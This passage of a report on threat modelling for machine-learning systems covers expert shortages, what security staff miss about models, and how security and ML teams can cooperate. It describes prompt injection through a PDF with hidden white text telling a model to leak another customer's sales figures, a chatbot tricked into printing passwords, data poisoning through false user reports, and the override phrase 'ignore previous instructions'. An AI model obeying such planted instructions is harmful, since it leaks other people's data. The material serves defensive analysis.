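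A company whose agent uses five tools can watch all five, but a large catalogue of servers is harder to monitor. Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch only about 27% of the already-listed servers that changed next, and would miss new arrivals altogether. Bharti recommends checking an entry whenever its description changes and regularly sweeping the whole catalogue.

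Watching the registry isn't enough, because a tool can behave differently while its entry stays the same. In *ProbeID* (2026), researchers sent identical requests to tools on 16 servers for 77 days. Seven tools responded differently than they had at the start, although no recorded server version changed. A different response isn't necessarily dangerous, but an analyst who relied on version numbers would not know to check. Over longer periods, tools change more visibly. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the original tools in its sample by the latest versions, and that the average number of tools per server tended to rise.

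In principle, analysts could revisit only the conclusions that a change affects, but they would need a record of the assumptions behind each one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report on AI risk models in general, proposes such a record, and updates after events such as the release of a much more capable model. It warns that relying only on a fixed schedule can lead to too few updates when things change quickly and wasted work when they don't. *Publish Your Threat Models! The benefits far outweigh the dangers* (2025) also recommends updates after new features and security incidents, with periodic (e.g. yearly) reviews as a further check.

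Even with perfect records, a team couldn't limit its review to the part that changed, because a new weakness can combine with any of the old ones. Adding one weakness to a list of 20 creates 40 new ordered pairs and 1,140 new ordered chains of three. Few teams have perfect records, and the Toreon study found that repeating the whole process was often the only practical way to revise a threat model. At Toreon's average of 69 hours, repeating it every quarter would take 276 expert hours a year for one system.

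## Why are there too few experts to do the work?

Large organisations have many systems, and the same few experts often have to serve all of them. For example, a company that makes a new threat model for each of its 200 systems once a year would need 13,800 expert hours, at Toreon's average of 69 hours each. An expert who works 1,600 hours a year and does nothing else can cover 23 systems, so the company would need about 8.6 experts. If it redid every system quarterly, it would need 34.5.

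Either number could be quite wrong. Some systems take much less than 69 hours, and a team with good notes may not have to start from scratch each quarter. But the calculation also assumes that experts never run penetration tests, deal with incidents or take training courses.

### Why queues form before the hours run out

Nine experts have 14,400 hours a year, 600 more than the company needs, but teams would still have to wait for them. Requests arrive unevenly and some projects take longer than others. If several teams ask for help in the same week, some must wait, even if an expert had nothing to do the week before. The less spare time the experts have, the longer they take to clear a backlog.

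For a single expert, queueing theory has a formula for the average wait:

wait = u / (1 − u) × (1 + c²) / 2 × S

Here u is the share of the expert's time spent on projects, S is the average length of a project, and c is the standard deviation of that length divided by the average. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that the expert finishes one project before starting the next. With Toreon's average of 69 hours and standard deviation of 32 hours, the wait is about 42 hours times u / (1 − u).

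| Share of the expert's time in use | Average wait in working hours | Average wait in weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 1 |
| 80% | 170 | 5 |
| 90% | 380 | 12 |
| 95% | 800 | 26 |
| 98% | 2,050 | 67 |

Going from 90% to 95% means only 80 more hours of work a year, roughly one extra project, but it doubles the wait.

Sharing a queue shortens the wait a lot. If any of the company's nine experts can take any project, the average wait is about 100 hours, or three weeks, by a standard approximation, even though the experts are busy 96% of the time. A tenth expert would cut it to less than 20 hours. But if the company instead added nine systems, demand would rise to 14,421 hours, slightly more than nine experts can supply, and the queue would keep growing.

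There is little data on how busy threat-modelling experts are. *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), published by the security training company SANS Institute, quotes its head, James Lyne, on security teams in general: "I rarely talk to teams that aren't running some version of 100%". That is one executive's impression, but a team that busy would have a long queue of work.

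### The backlog at seven Dutch organisations

Verreydt and colleagues found a backlog when they interviewed 13 security practitioners in 2022 and 2023. Security teams were catching up on high-risk applications that were already in use, which left them less time for new ones at the design stage, when changes are easiest. One participant said they could not yet support every team "because we just have so many development teams". Participants overwhelmingly agreed that a threat model needs regular reassessment, but most teams created one and rarely went back to it.

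The size of the job also depended on when teams started. Those that started too late faced a very large system, while those that started too early didn't know what they were analysing. Developers got bored in long sessions, and some were reluctant to begin on a large system at all. One participant said the time STRIDE takes grows "exponentially" with the number of data flows in and out of an application. This is probably an exaggeration, because the number of STRIDE combinations grows only steadily, unless the participant was also counting the ways threats combine.

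Experts spent some of their scarce time on work that others could have done beforehand. Architecture documents were usually missing or out of date, so sessions began with people correcting the diagram, which one participant called "a bit of a waste of time".

Development teams were mostly responsible for following up on the experts' findings, but their product owners often had other priorities, so some problems went unfixed. These tended to turn up again in penetration tests.

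Two participants wanted incident responders to join the sessions because responders know which attacks actually happen, but they rarely had time. Responders may also not have much experience with AI systems to share yet. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 71% of organisations had not run any exercises for AI incidents.

Training new experts is slow too. In a longer account of the same interviews, Sion, Verreydt and Yskout (2023) report that most of the organisations had introduced threat modelling only about five years earlier, usually because someone on the security team already had experience with penetration testing. One organisation hired an outside expert, and an employee shadowed the expert for three months.

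The interviews covered large organisations in critical sectors, all with their own security teams, and most participants were keen advocates of threat modelling. Smaller companies may well have less capacity. The interviews did not look at machine-learning systems in particular.

### What experts look at first

Experts with too little time have to decide what to skip. In *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) watched 12 medical-device security experts do threat modelling. Each expert thought aloud while reviewing two of three invented devices (an insulin pump, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer), with up to 30 minutes per device.

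The experts worked through the diagram in order in only 7 of the 24 reviews. In 6 they followed a use case, such as performing an operation or installing an update, and in the other 11 they mixed approaches or had no obvious structure. The title comes from an expert's complaint about rigid methods, not a shortage of time. The expert said that formal threat-modelling processes stopped them from following up promising leads.

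Patient safety largely determined the order of the analysis. One expert began with the path from the surgeon's controls to the robot and gave less weight to servers that only analyse data in the background, because a failure there might expose patient data but wouldn't injure anyone. This is sensible for an ordinary robot, but if the manufacturer trained a model on data from those servers, an attacker could start there and eventually affect an operation.

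The experts also relied on past experience. One who didn't know surgical robots went straight to the network ports, knowing that manufacturers tend to leave some open for updates. These shortcuts save a lot of time, but experts only have them for technology similar to what they have seen before.

All 12 experts decided at some point that the device maker couldn't remove a particular threat and that somebody else, such as the maker of the patient's phone, would have to handle it. None of them checked the finished threat model for gaps. Only two considered an attack that harms many patients at once, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to analyse such attacks.

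The study by Thompson and colleagues suggests why experts are scarce. Nine of the 12 experts had at least ten years of experience, and junior staff whom the researchers approached said they lacked experience because senior people usually do this work. The researchers didn't measure how many threats the experts missed, so the study can't show whether the experts' choices were good.

### What the workforce surveys count

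No workforce survey seems to count threat-modelling experts, let alone those who also know machine learning. The available figures cover security staff in general. ISACA (2025), a professional association, found in its annual global survey that 55% of security teams were understaffed and 65% had unfilled posts. The share of employers training staff from other fields to move into security fell to 29%, from 41% a year earlier.

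The SANS Institute survey had 947 respondents, mostly security leaders and more than half of them in North America. They had to choose whether "not having the right staff" or "not enough staff" was the bigger problem. The first was chosen by 60% and the second by 40%, a gap of 20 points, compared with four the year before. SANS sells training, so it has an interest in this result, and the forced choice hides how many organisations have both problems.

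In the survey, 60% of respondents named a lack of time due to workload as the biggest barrier to training. Security practitioners who are already behind on threat modelling will struggle to find time to study machine learning. Only 38% of organisations gave their staff comprehensive training in AI security. Hiring is also slow, with 55% of senior hires taking six months or longer.

ISC2 (2025), a membership body for security professionals, surveyed 16,029 security practitioners and decision-makers online in May and June 2025. It found that 41% named AI as a top skill need, ahead of cloud security at 36%. But "AI skills" can mean using AI tools to defend ordinary systems, which doesn't teach anyone how data poisoning works. A better indicator is that 35% were studying at-risk AI products to understand their vulnerabilities, though this figure doesn't show how much they had learned so far.

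Employers are asking for more security staff with AI skills. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports that 28.5% of security job adverts in the G7 countries mentioned AI skills, up from 14.2% a year earlier. *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (Markovic, 2026) attributes the figures to Cisco-led research by the AI Workforce Consortium. Senior roles grew by 65% and junior roles by only 5.9%, which is a poor sign for the future supply of experts. However, job adverts don't show what employers' current staff already know.

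There is no clear sign yet that AI tools are freeing up experts' time. When ISC2 (2026) asked how AI had changed the time security professionals spend on hands-on work, 35% reported less, 32% more and 33% no change.

### Rules that add to the queue

Regulators increasingly require threat modelling, according to *Twenty Years of Scaling Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2026), which cites the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the US supply-chain guidance NIST 800-161 and the FDA's guidance for new medical devices. These can apply to products that contain AI, though none is specifically about it. The ETSI standard, which is written specifically for AI, also requires threat modelling.

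Such rules can get a neglected system analysed, but they don't supply the experts to do it. In the SANS Institute survey, 95% of organisations said regulation affected their hiring, up from 40% in 2025. The figures cover security regulation in general, and the rise is surprisingly large for one year, but they suggest that many employers are now looking for specialists at the same time.

Requiring threat modelling may also lower its quality. Participants in the Dutch interviews feared that teams who had to do it would treat it as a box to tick, and one thought such teams would stop writing things down. The FDA lets manufacturers choose their method, so a company short of experts can pick a less demanding one.

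### Letting developers do it

The argument so far assumes that experts must lead every threat model, which Shostack has disputed for twenty years. When he joined Microsoft in 2006, the Windows division alone had 6,000 engineers, and threat modelling was a process of roughly 17 steps that began with "list all your assumptions", a first step he calls impossible. The process worked very well with certain experts in the room, but after they left it "sometimes worked and sometimes went sideways". So he simplified the method and designed it around engineers, and he says the field now has approaches "that we can teach and that produce consistent results".

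Tuma and colleagues' study gives this some support, because its novice developers found correct threats about twice as fast as the security-trained staff at the other firm. "Consistent" is harder to accept, because results varied widely between student teams in Mbaka and Tuma's experiment. Those students had far less practice than a developer who does threat modelling regularly, but Shostack, who sells training in it, gives no measurements of his own.

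In the 45-hour Toreon project, the kick-off, the checks and the review took 14 expert hours. If experts did only these parts and developers did the rest, the company with 200 systems would need about 2.7 experts instead of 8.6. The developers would probably be slower than experts at this work, at least at first.

Siddhi and Coles, who both work at Dell, wrote *Threat Modeling at Scale* for SAFECode, an industry group for software security. The paper lists 23 requirements for a company to work this way and calls 12 of them essential. Developers need training, practice and time in their schedules for the work. They should be able to do it without an expert where appropriate, using a shared library of threats that someone keeps up to date. The company also needs a way to combine the threat models of separate components.

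Siddhi and Coles call entirely manual threat modelling at scale "not practical". They rank the ability to chain threats together as only good to have. That seems too low for machine-learning systems, because many attacks on them depend on several weaknesses in different places.

The Dutch practitioners disagreed about how far developers can learn to do threat modelling without help. One didn't expect teams to work completely by themselves "any time soon". Another thought them "perfectly capable of doing it themselves if they have seen it once", apart from a last 5% that only security experts notice. Coaching therefore depends on having a coach who can notice that 5%.

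With machine learning, the coach may not know the threats the team has missed. The developers are often ML practitioners, who may have no security training, so they will probably miss more than 5%. If they rent their model, like the e-mail company, they may also be unable to describe the whole system. Verreydt and colleagues found that suppliers vary in how much security documentation they provide.

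Suppose that 50 of the 200 systems use machine learning and that only one of the nine experts understands it. Those 50 systems need 3,450 expert hours a year, more than twice what that expert has available, while the other eight have about 2,450 hours to spare. Coaching would cut the 3,450 hours to about 1,070, which one person could manage. But this works only if the ML practitioners can find most of the threats themselves. Otherwise, the expert has to go back over each diagram, and most of the saving is lost.

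## What do security practitioners miss when they do not understand machine learning?

Rather than wait for its one machine-learning expert, the company with 200 systems might send one of its other eight experts to analyse a system that uses a model. That expert would know how to run a session, draw the diagram and work through STRIDE. But without understanding models, they could still make mistakes when drawing the diagram, interpreting the threat categories, judging how serious a threat is, and choosing a defence.

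### How a gap in knowledge becomes a missed threat

Analysts only examine what they have drawn. An expert who is used to rented software would probably draw the e-mail company's model provider only as an outside party, as they might for a firm that hosts a database. But a hosted database returns what the company put into it, while a rented model's output also depends on the data that somebody else trained it on. That training data is an asset even though the company has never seen it, and an analyst who leaves it out of the diagram won't ask who could have altered it. The STRIDE table doesn't help, because it lists only spoofing and repudiation for an outside party, not tampering.

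Even with the training data on the diagram, an analyst can read a threat category too narrowly. "Tampering" usually brings to mind breaking into a database or altering a message in transit, but an attacker can also tamper with training data by submitting bad data through the same form as everyone else. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) reinterprets each of the six categories for AI systems. Tampering includes contaminating the training data, information disclosure includes recovering private training data by querying a model repeatedly, and elevation of privilege includes getting a model to ignore its safety training. Hernan and colleagues reasonably told analysts not to worry about which category a threat belongs to. But analysts also use the categories as reminders of what to look for, so those who read them narrowly will look for fewer kinds of threat.

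Some analysts will find the threat and then rank it too low. A backdoor attack requires access to the training data, and analysts may assume this takes a major break-in if they don't know that attackers can sometimes buy expired web domains listed in a public dataset. They may also underrate the harm, because a model that sometimes gives wrong answers looks like a quality problem for the developers. Analysts can also rank a threat too high. Someone who has just read about model extraction might make it a high priority for the e-mail system, even though the stolen parameters would belong to the provider.

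The last mistake is to trust a familiar defence where it doesn't work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that many security professionals with web application experience think the two attacks are alike. This claim is based on conversations with colleagues, not a count.

SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a piece of SQL into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs it as a command. Developers can reliably prevent this by using queries that keep the command separate from the user's text. They can't do the same with a language model, because it has no such separation.

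An expert who thinks the two attacks are alike might put a filter in front of the model to block phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". David C warns against this because attackers can reword the instruction in endless ways. The threat model would then list prompt injection with a defence beside it. This could be worse than leaving the attack out, since a reviewer would assume somebody had dealt with it.

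### A malicious PDF

Suppose a customer of the e-mail company sends a PDF with white text on a white background. The hidden text contains instructions for any language model that reads it to put another customer's sales figures in the sender's next report. (David C gives a similar example, in which a CV contains hidden instructions for a recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview.) The table shows what an analyst might write about the PDF-reading process and the attachments that flow into it.

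| Threat type | What a plain STRIDE reading records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone sends an e-mail in a customer's name | A genuine customer can carry out the attack |
| Tampering | Someone alters the PDF on its way, or changes the program that reads it | The PDF arrives unaltered, with the attacker's instructions already in it |
| Repudiation | A customer denies having sent a PDF | The company can't tell which document caused a false entry in a report |
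| Information disclosure | Someone intercepts the PDF | The model copies confidential figures into a report, and the system delivers it to the attacker |
| Denial of service | Someone floods the system with huge attachments | A short document makes the model do a huge amount of work |
| Elevation of privilege | A flaw in the PDF reader lets an attacker run code | Text in the PDF steers a process that can reach data the sender can't |

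The middle column competently covers all six threat types and leads to sensible defences, such as checking senders, encrypting connections, scanning for malware, limiting file sizes and keeping the PDF reader up to date. None of them would stop this PDF, which contains no malware and comes from a real customer.

An analyst can fill in most of the right-hand column without knowing how to train a model. It may be enough to know that a language model can follow instructions in anything it reads. An experienced security practitioner could then treat the model like any other program that an outsider might control. David C passes on the rule that when a model processes something from an outsider, its privileges should drop to the outsider's. Under this rule, the process that reads a customer's PDF would have no access to other customers' records.

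Without that fact, even a method adapted for AI may not help. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three methods on the e-mail system. The one based on STRIDE covered several attacks on models, including evasion and extraction, but produced no prompt injection threat for any of the four model-assisted processes. The other two methods flagged prompt injection for all four.

Seven of the company's developers read a report on the results. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said of data leaks through cloud services, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". These developers built the system, so their comments don't show what security practitioners would miss.

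Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried similar attacks on a test chatbot that took in customers' e-mails. One malicious e-mail made the chatbot print a list of users with their passwords and a message saying it had made the sender an administrator. Instructions hidden in retrieved documents worked 75% of the time. The success rate fell to 10% after the researchers stripped out markup and told the model which text came from e-mails.

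That is a big improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of working, an attacker who sent ten documents would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The real odds could be quite different, because the researchers tested only ten hidden-instruction prompts, three times each.

### A classifier that learns from user reports

An online marketplace uses a classifier to hide fraudulent listings. Buyers can report a listing as fraudulent, and the company retrains the classifier on their reports every week. A dishonest seller of refurbished phones opens a few hundred accounts and uses them to report honest rivals' listings.

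An analyst doing a plain STRIDE reading would note that someone could log in as another buyer (spoofing), that someone could alter a report on its way to the company, edit the report database or replace the classifier file (tampering), and that a buyer could deny having made a report (repudiation). The obvious defences are strong logins, encrypted connections, restricted database access, checksums that reveal altered files and a log of who reported what.

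The seller can get past all of these. Each false report comes from a valid account through the normal form, and the checksum confirms that nobody has changed it since. The company's own retraining program then alters the classifier, with permission to do so. Restoring the database from a backup won't help if the backup contains the false reports.

Someone with experience of online fraud might well think of false reports without knowing any machine learning, but could still misjudge the harm. Retraining on false reports can make the classifier hide listings that nobody has reported, including new ones. Without retraining, a false report affects only one listing, which a moderator can restore.

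The number of false reports can also mislead an analyst. Suppose buyers make 10,000 genuine reports a week and the seller adds 300 false ones, all about refurbished phones. The false reports are about 3% of the total, which looks like noise. But if only 200 of the genuine reports are about refurbished phones, 60% of the reports about those phones are false.

Microsoft once released a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Within 24 hours, users had made it post harmful tweets just by sending it harmful messages, according to Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*.

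Kakkad and colleagues also asked 12 professionals in security and machine learning how companies should protect their models. One stressed encrypting data to make it tamper-proof, and two thought that basic security hygiene could prevent attacks. Neither measure would stop the phone seller, but the question was general, so the professionals may have had other attacks in mind.

### What security staff have told researchers

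These examples show how an analyst could miss a threat, but it is harder to say how often that happens. The best-known evidence is *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, for which Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) at Microsoft interviewed staff at 28 organisations. At each organisation, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person.

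Only 5 of the 28 organisations said they had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Ten of the 28 were in cybersecurity, so at least half of those lacked it. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they didn't have the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. One security analyst, whose main worries were targeted phishing and malware, said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

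Many security analysts expected the algorithms in popular machine-learning libraries, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, to be secure against these attacks already. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the analysts were thinking of ordinary software, where they could expect Google or Facebook to have tested a library thoroughly before releasing it. But a bug-free library can still train a model on poisoned data. Organisations that rented their models tended to leave security to the provider, which makes it easy to omit the provider's training data from a threat-model diagram.

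The interviewers also went through a list of 11 attacks and asked which one would affect the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, and nobody chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain. Each could pick only one attack, so this doesn't show that they would overlook the supply chain in a threat model. It also doesn't show that the ten would have thought of poisoning without the list.

The figure of 5 in 28 is also weaker evidence about security practitioners than it looks, because it describes whole organisations and combines answers from developers and security staff. It is old too, coming from a 2020 study that predates the term "prompt injection" by two years.

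More recent interviews suggest that some security staff now know about the main attacks on language models. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people at 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. All of them worked in security operations centres, which watch for attacks and respond to them. The researchers asked about five risks of using language models in these centres: made-up answers, bias, declining performance, over-reliance and data leaks. They deliberately left out attack techniques, but many participants brought up prompt injection and data poisoning and expressed strong concerns about them.

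Participants who test their own organisation's defences by attacking them were especially worried about models with powerful permissions. One had found a misconfigured Copilot assistant that let them see every employee's salary. These participants would probably include prompt injection in a threat model.

Their understanding of how models work was patchier. Many admitted that they didn't understand what language models can do, including an engineer who used them every day. That engineer worried that a model might favour common threats over rare ones when ranking alerts, but felt unable to do anything about it because the provider was responsible for the training data. Someone who thinks this way might well leave the training data out of a threat model, even though they know it matters. Another participant said that a technical system isn't biased unless someone builds the bias in, which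 overlooks the bias a model can pick up from its training data.

Participants also seemed to misjudge risk. One engineer rated the risk of attack as high for publicly accessible models and lower for private applications. The e-mail system is a private application, but anyone who can send it a PDF can reach its model. Almost all participants thought a company could easily reduce the risk of data leaks by hosting the model itself. This keeps the data away from the provider, but it wouldn't stop a model from copying one customer's figures into another customer's report.

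Thurner and colleagues asked participants to sketch how they would use a language model in their own work, then discussed what could go wrong. They were not studying threat modelling, and they accepted only people with hands-on experience of language models, turning away three volunteers who had none. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about security practitioners who are new to the technology, who are the most likely to miss something.

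### Does a security background make people more alert?

Kakkad and colleagues report that, among the 12 professionals they surveyed, concern about attacks on machine learning was associated with education or work experience in security, but not with a background in machine learning. This seems to contradict the idea that security practitioners overlook these attacks.

Being concerned about security is very different from being able to identify threats. The measure of concern seems to have been a single question about how relevant security is to machine learning, and people can answer "extremely relevant" without being able to name an attack. The participants also rated tampering and information disclosure as the most critical STRIDE categories, but someone thinking of a stolen database password and someone thinking of false user reports could both have given tampering the top score.

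The answers don't clearly show more concern among people with a security education either:

| Security education | Extremely relevant | Moderately relevant | Relevant, but no interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (7 people) | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| No (5 people) | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Everyone with a security education thought security was at least moderately relevant, but people without one were more likely to choose the strongest answer.

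The statistics also have a problem. Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a result this lopsided would be if the two variables were unrelated. There are 792 ways to choose which 7 of the 12 people have a security education, and 28 of them give exactly the table above. They report 28/792, or 0.035, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the test should also count every other table that is at least as unlikely, which brings the total to 57 of the 792, or 0.07, above the threshold.

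The same correction raises the p-value for security work experience from 0.017 to about 0.8, which is no evidence of a link. The table that appears to cover machine-learning education also comes out at about 0.07, so the contrast between the two backgrounds largely disappears.

With only 12 people, one answer can change the conclusion. If the one person with a security education who chose "extremely relevant" had chosen "moderately relevant", the corrected figure would have been 0.01 instead of 0.07. Kakkad and colleagues also recruited participants through a conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for their university's alumni, so the sample was not random.

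In a second study in the same paper, 15 students, ten of them specialising in information security, tried to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it would misclassify orders for a particular cookie. They knew the goal and had 15 minutes. None succeeded, although 12 had solved an easier exercise on how a model learns from user input. This suggests that an interest in security doesn't automatically bring the skill to attack a model. But carrying out an attack in 15 minutes is much harder than listing it in a threat model, and the study had no comparison group of machine-learning students.

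### Who the studies asked

Most research on what people know about attacks on ML models covers ML practitioners. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed them about how organisations approach these attacks, and *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) also interviewed ML practitioners. *Towards More Practical Threat Models* (2023) uses a sample of 271 AI practitioners. These studies can show what people who build models don't know about security, but the gaps in a security practitioner's knowledge may be quite different.

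Later work that cites such studies can easily lose this distinction. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) warns that people who don't separate machine-learning security from general IT security may overestimate established defences. Relying on a filter to stop prompt injection is the same mistake, but the warning comes from research on ML practitioners. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), which proposes a threat-modelling method for applications built on language models, states that ordinary software security practices are "likely to overlook, mishandle, or ignore" the new threats. That may be true, but the claim is about practices, and a well-informed practitioner could follow them and still spot the threats.

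There is less evidence that security practitioners miss ML-specific threats than the frequent repetition of the claim suggests. The direct evidence comes mainly from the 2020 interviews, David C's observations and some of the misunderstandings that Thurner and colleagues recorded. Nobody seems to have published a study in which researchers watched security practitioners threat-model a machine-learning system. Thompson and colleagues probably came closest. They watched experts look for threats in invented medical devices, which were based on real products with known vulnerabilities, but they did not set out to test what the experts knew about machine learning.

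## Can security and machine-learning teams fill each other's gaps?

If security practitioners don't understand models, the obvious remedy is to have them work with people who do. At the marketplace that retrains its fraud classifier on buyers' reports, a security practitioner would ask who can add to the report database, and a data scientist would know that every report becomes training data within a week. Neither piece of information is alarming alone, but together they reveal most of the phone seller's attack.

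ML practitioners can also improve the diagram, because they know where the data comes from, how often the model changes and which models feed into others. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues asked 15 people at small European firms to describe and draw a machine-learning project. Six said their project contained several uses of machine learning or several pipelines, and one had models "chained one after the other". An analyst working alone might draw that chain as a single process.

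Pooling facts about the system only helps if somebody recognises the attack. Membership inference is harder to imagine than false reports. A data scientist may know which patients are in the training data, and a security practitioner may know who can query the model, without either realising that queries can reveal whose records were used. A mixed team therefore needs at least one person who understands adversarial machine learning, which many ML practitioners don't know.

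### What data scientists knew about attacks

The most detailed evidence comes from Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing site Upwork, without mentioning security, and interviewed them. Nearly half didn't know about adversarial machine learning, and some others confused it with generative adversarial networks, a similarly named way of training models.

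Only one participant had tested a model against attacks before releasing it, and none monitored their models for attacks afterwards. Most did test their models, but for accuracy or for odd inputs such as negative numbers. One invited colleagues to try any input they liked and promised, "I'll give you a treat if you can break the model". Such informal testing could expose a weakness by luck, but it is unlikely to find the kind of input an attacker would calculate to fool the model.

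Several participants misunderstood what an attacker needs. One worked for a firm whose customers could query its models directly, but believed that evasion required breaking deep into the firm's servers. A customer could probably do it just by sending queries. Another worked with models trained on sensitive financial data and expected the security team to stop any attack first. But a dishonest client who can query such a model may be able to extract some of the data without having to get past the security team.

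The second mistake is especially bad for a mixed team. The security analysts whom Kumar and colleagues interviewed in 2020 expected machine-learning libraries to be secure already, while this data scientist expected the security team to have dealt with the problem. If analysts and data scientists bring these assumptions to a session, each group may leave the other to secure the model.

Bieringer and colleagues found that practitioners often started by describing an attack on a model but ended up describing a conventional one. One said that evasion would require the attacker to know "which keys we use". Another thought membership inference was possible only "if you break in". A third took "backdoor" to mean a malicious Python module and drew that on the diagram. Both the malicious module and the kind of backdoor the researchers were asking about belong in a threat model.

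Thirteen of the 15 participants mentioned defences, and all 13 named a conventional one, such as passwords or encryption. Eight mentioned something that makes a model harder to attack, such as having a person check its outputs, though they had often introduced it for other reasons. A mixed team could at least identify these unintended defences and make sure nobody removes them to save money.

Choosing the right people for the team may be difficult, because job titles and self-assessments look like poor guides to who will spot an attack. One of the four participants who worked in cybersecurity couldn't yet imagine how evasion would work in real life. Another participant, who reported no knowledge of security or adversarial machine learning, correctly explained that an outsider could send in 100,000 images, collect the results and build a copy of the model. With 15 participants, this is only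 weak evidence.

Both studies predate today's language-model products. Bieringer and colleagues first published theirs in 2021 as *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning*. The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but says the COVID-19 pandemic forced them online, so they more likely took place in 2020. Mink and colleagues recruited people who had worked on predictive models. A data scientist today has probably at least heard of prompt injection.

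Newer research doesn't show how much has changed. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews studies of how companies handle the risks of AI, including security, and found that most studies up to August 2025 did not focus on generative AI. The developers who assessed the e-mail system for Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked for checklists and short training sessions on threats to generative AI, so at least some practitioners still see a gap in their knowledge.

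### The same words for different things

Security and machine-learning specialists can misunderstand each other even when they know their own fields well. The table shows how each group typically uses four terms, although usage varies within each group.

| Term | In security | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A document listing a system's parts, the threats to them and the responses | Assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do |
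| Robustness | The system keeps running despite bad input or heavy use | The model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs change |
| Attack | Something an intruder does to a system, often in several steps | A method of making a model fail, often an algorithm that calculates the input |
| Backdoor | A hidden way into a program or computer | A hidden signal that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer |

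Suppose an analyst asks the e-mail company's developers whether the PDF process is robust. They say yes, because the model works well on poor scans and unusual layouts. Both sides have been honest, but the analyst wrongly records in the threat model that the process can handle malicious documents, which nobody has tested.

Broader terms cause similar trouble. Developers interviewed for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) consistently talked about engineering failures, such as made-up answers, privacy leaks and unreliability, when asked about "AI safety". Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, point out that "AI security" can mean either protecting AI systems from hackers or the effects of AI on national security. They suggest a shared glossary and tests of whether its definitions help people understand each other. They also warn against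 standardising too early, since some disputes over words reflect real disagreements about goals.

A team may not need a glossary for a single threat model. The analyst could instead ask what happens when a customer sends a PDF containing instructions for the model.

### Nobody owns the model

Someone also has to act on the team's findings. When Mink and colleagues asked who was responsible for protecting models, different participants named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT staff and the company's owner. One said, "It's not my problem, actually". Only one participant reported having a dedicated team for attacks on machine learning.

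The model is an asset, but it is hard to assign ownership because an attack can start with one team and take effect in another. For example, a backdoor gets in during data collection but causes damage only after deployment. The data scientists in the study often didn't know how colleagues had gathered or cleaned their data, and one data engineer knew little about what the models would need. Several participants treated the data as internal and therefore safe, without knowing whether anyone had protected it.

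Participants often had just as little contact with the security team. One said the two sides had never worked on a project together and lived in "two different sets of worlds". Companies encouraged staff to share ideas at hackathons and lunchtime talks, but no participant reported a session on adversarial machine learning or one that involved the security team.

Companies that rent their models may expect someone outside the company to take responsibility for the risks. In the survey for *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), 88% of organisations thought that the developers of large general-purpose models, not the users, should deal with the risks of generative AI. This makes some sense for a flaw in the model itself. But the provider doesn't decide which customer records the e-mail company's model can read, so the company has to make somebody responsible for that.

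An owner also has to settle trade-offs. Some defences make a model less accurate. One of Mink and colleagues' participants said that a bank would not accept losing money this way, so the security staff had to adapt. A mixed team can describe that conflict, but it usually can't decide how much accuracy the business should give up.

### One red team or two?

The same division exists in red-teaming, which means testing a system by simulating attacks on it. A good red team first works out who might attack the system and what they would want, so its work overlaps with threat modelling.

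*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should treat AI red-teaming as a branch of ordinary cyber red-teaming. It draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, which none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported planning the exercise with the client, scanning the system, or analysing or exploiting its conventional vulnerabilities.

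This contrast may partly come from how reviewers sort papers. They are likely to count a paper about attacking a model as AI red-teaming, whoever wrote it. Published papers also may not show what companies do, especially since many companies keep their tests private.

According to Sinha and colleagues, AI red teams lack several things that cyber red teams have developed over decades:

- They often don't imitate realistic attackers. A team might work hard to make a chatbot reveal information that anyone could find with a web search.
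- They often lack rules of engagement, the agreement that sets out what testers may attack and what happens to their findings.
- They have few well-maintained tools, because much of the available software is leftover research code.

Cyber red teams need to learn how models fail. An ordinary software flaw often comes from one identifiable mistake, such as a misconfigured access control, and a small code change may fix it. A model's failure may be rare, hard to explain and impossible to patch completely. Sinha and colleagues note that security teams have faced unfixable flaws before, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. Security teams handled those by blocking known attacks and adding other layers of protection, and the same approach could work for models.

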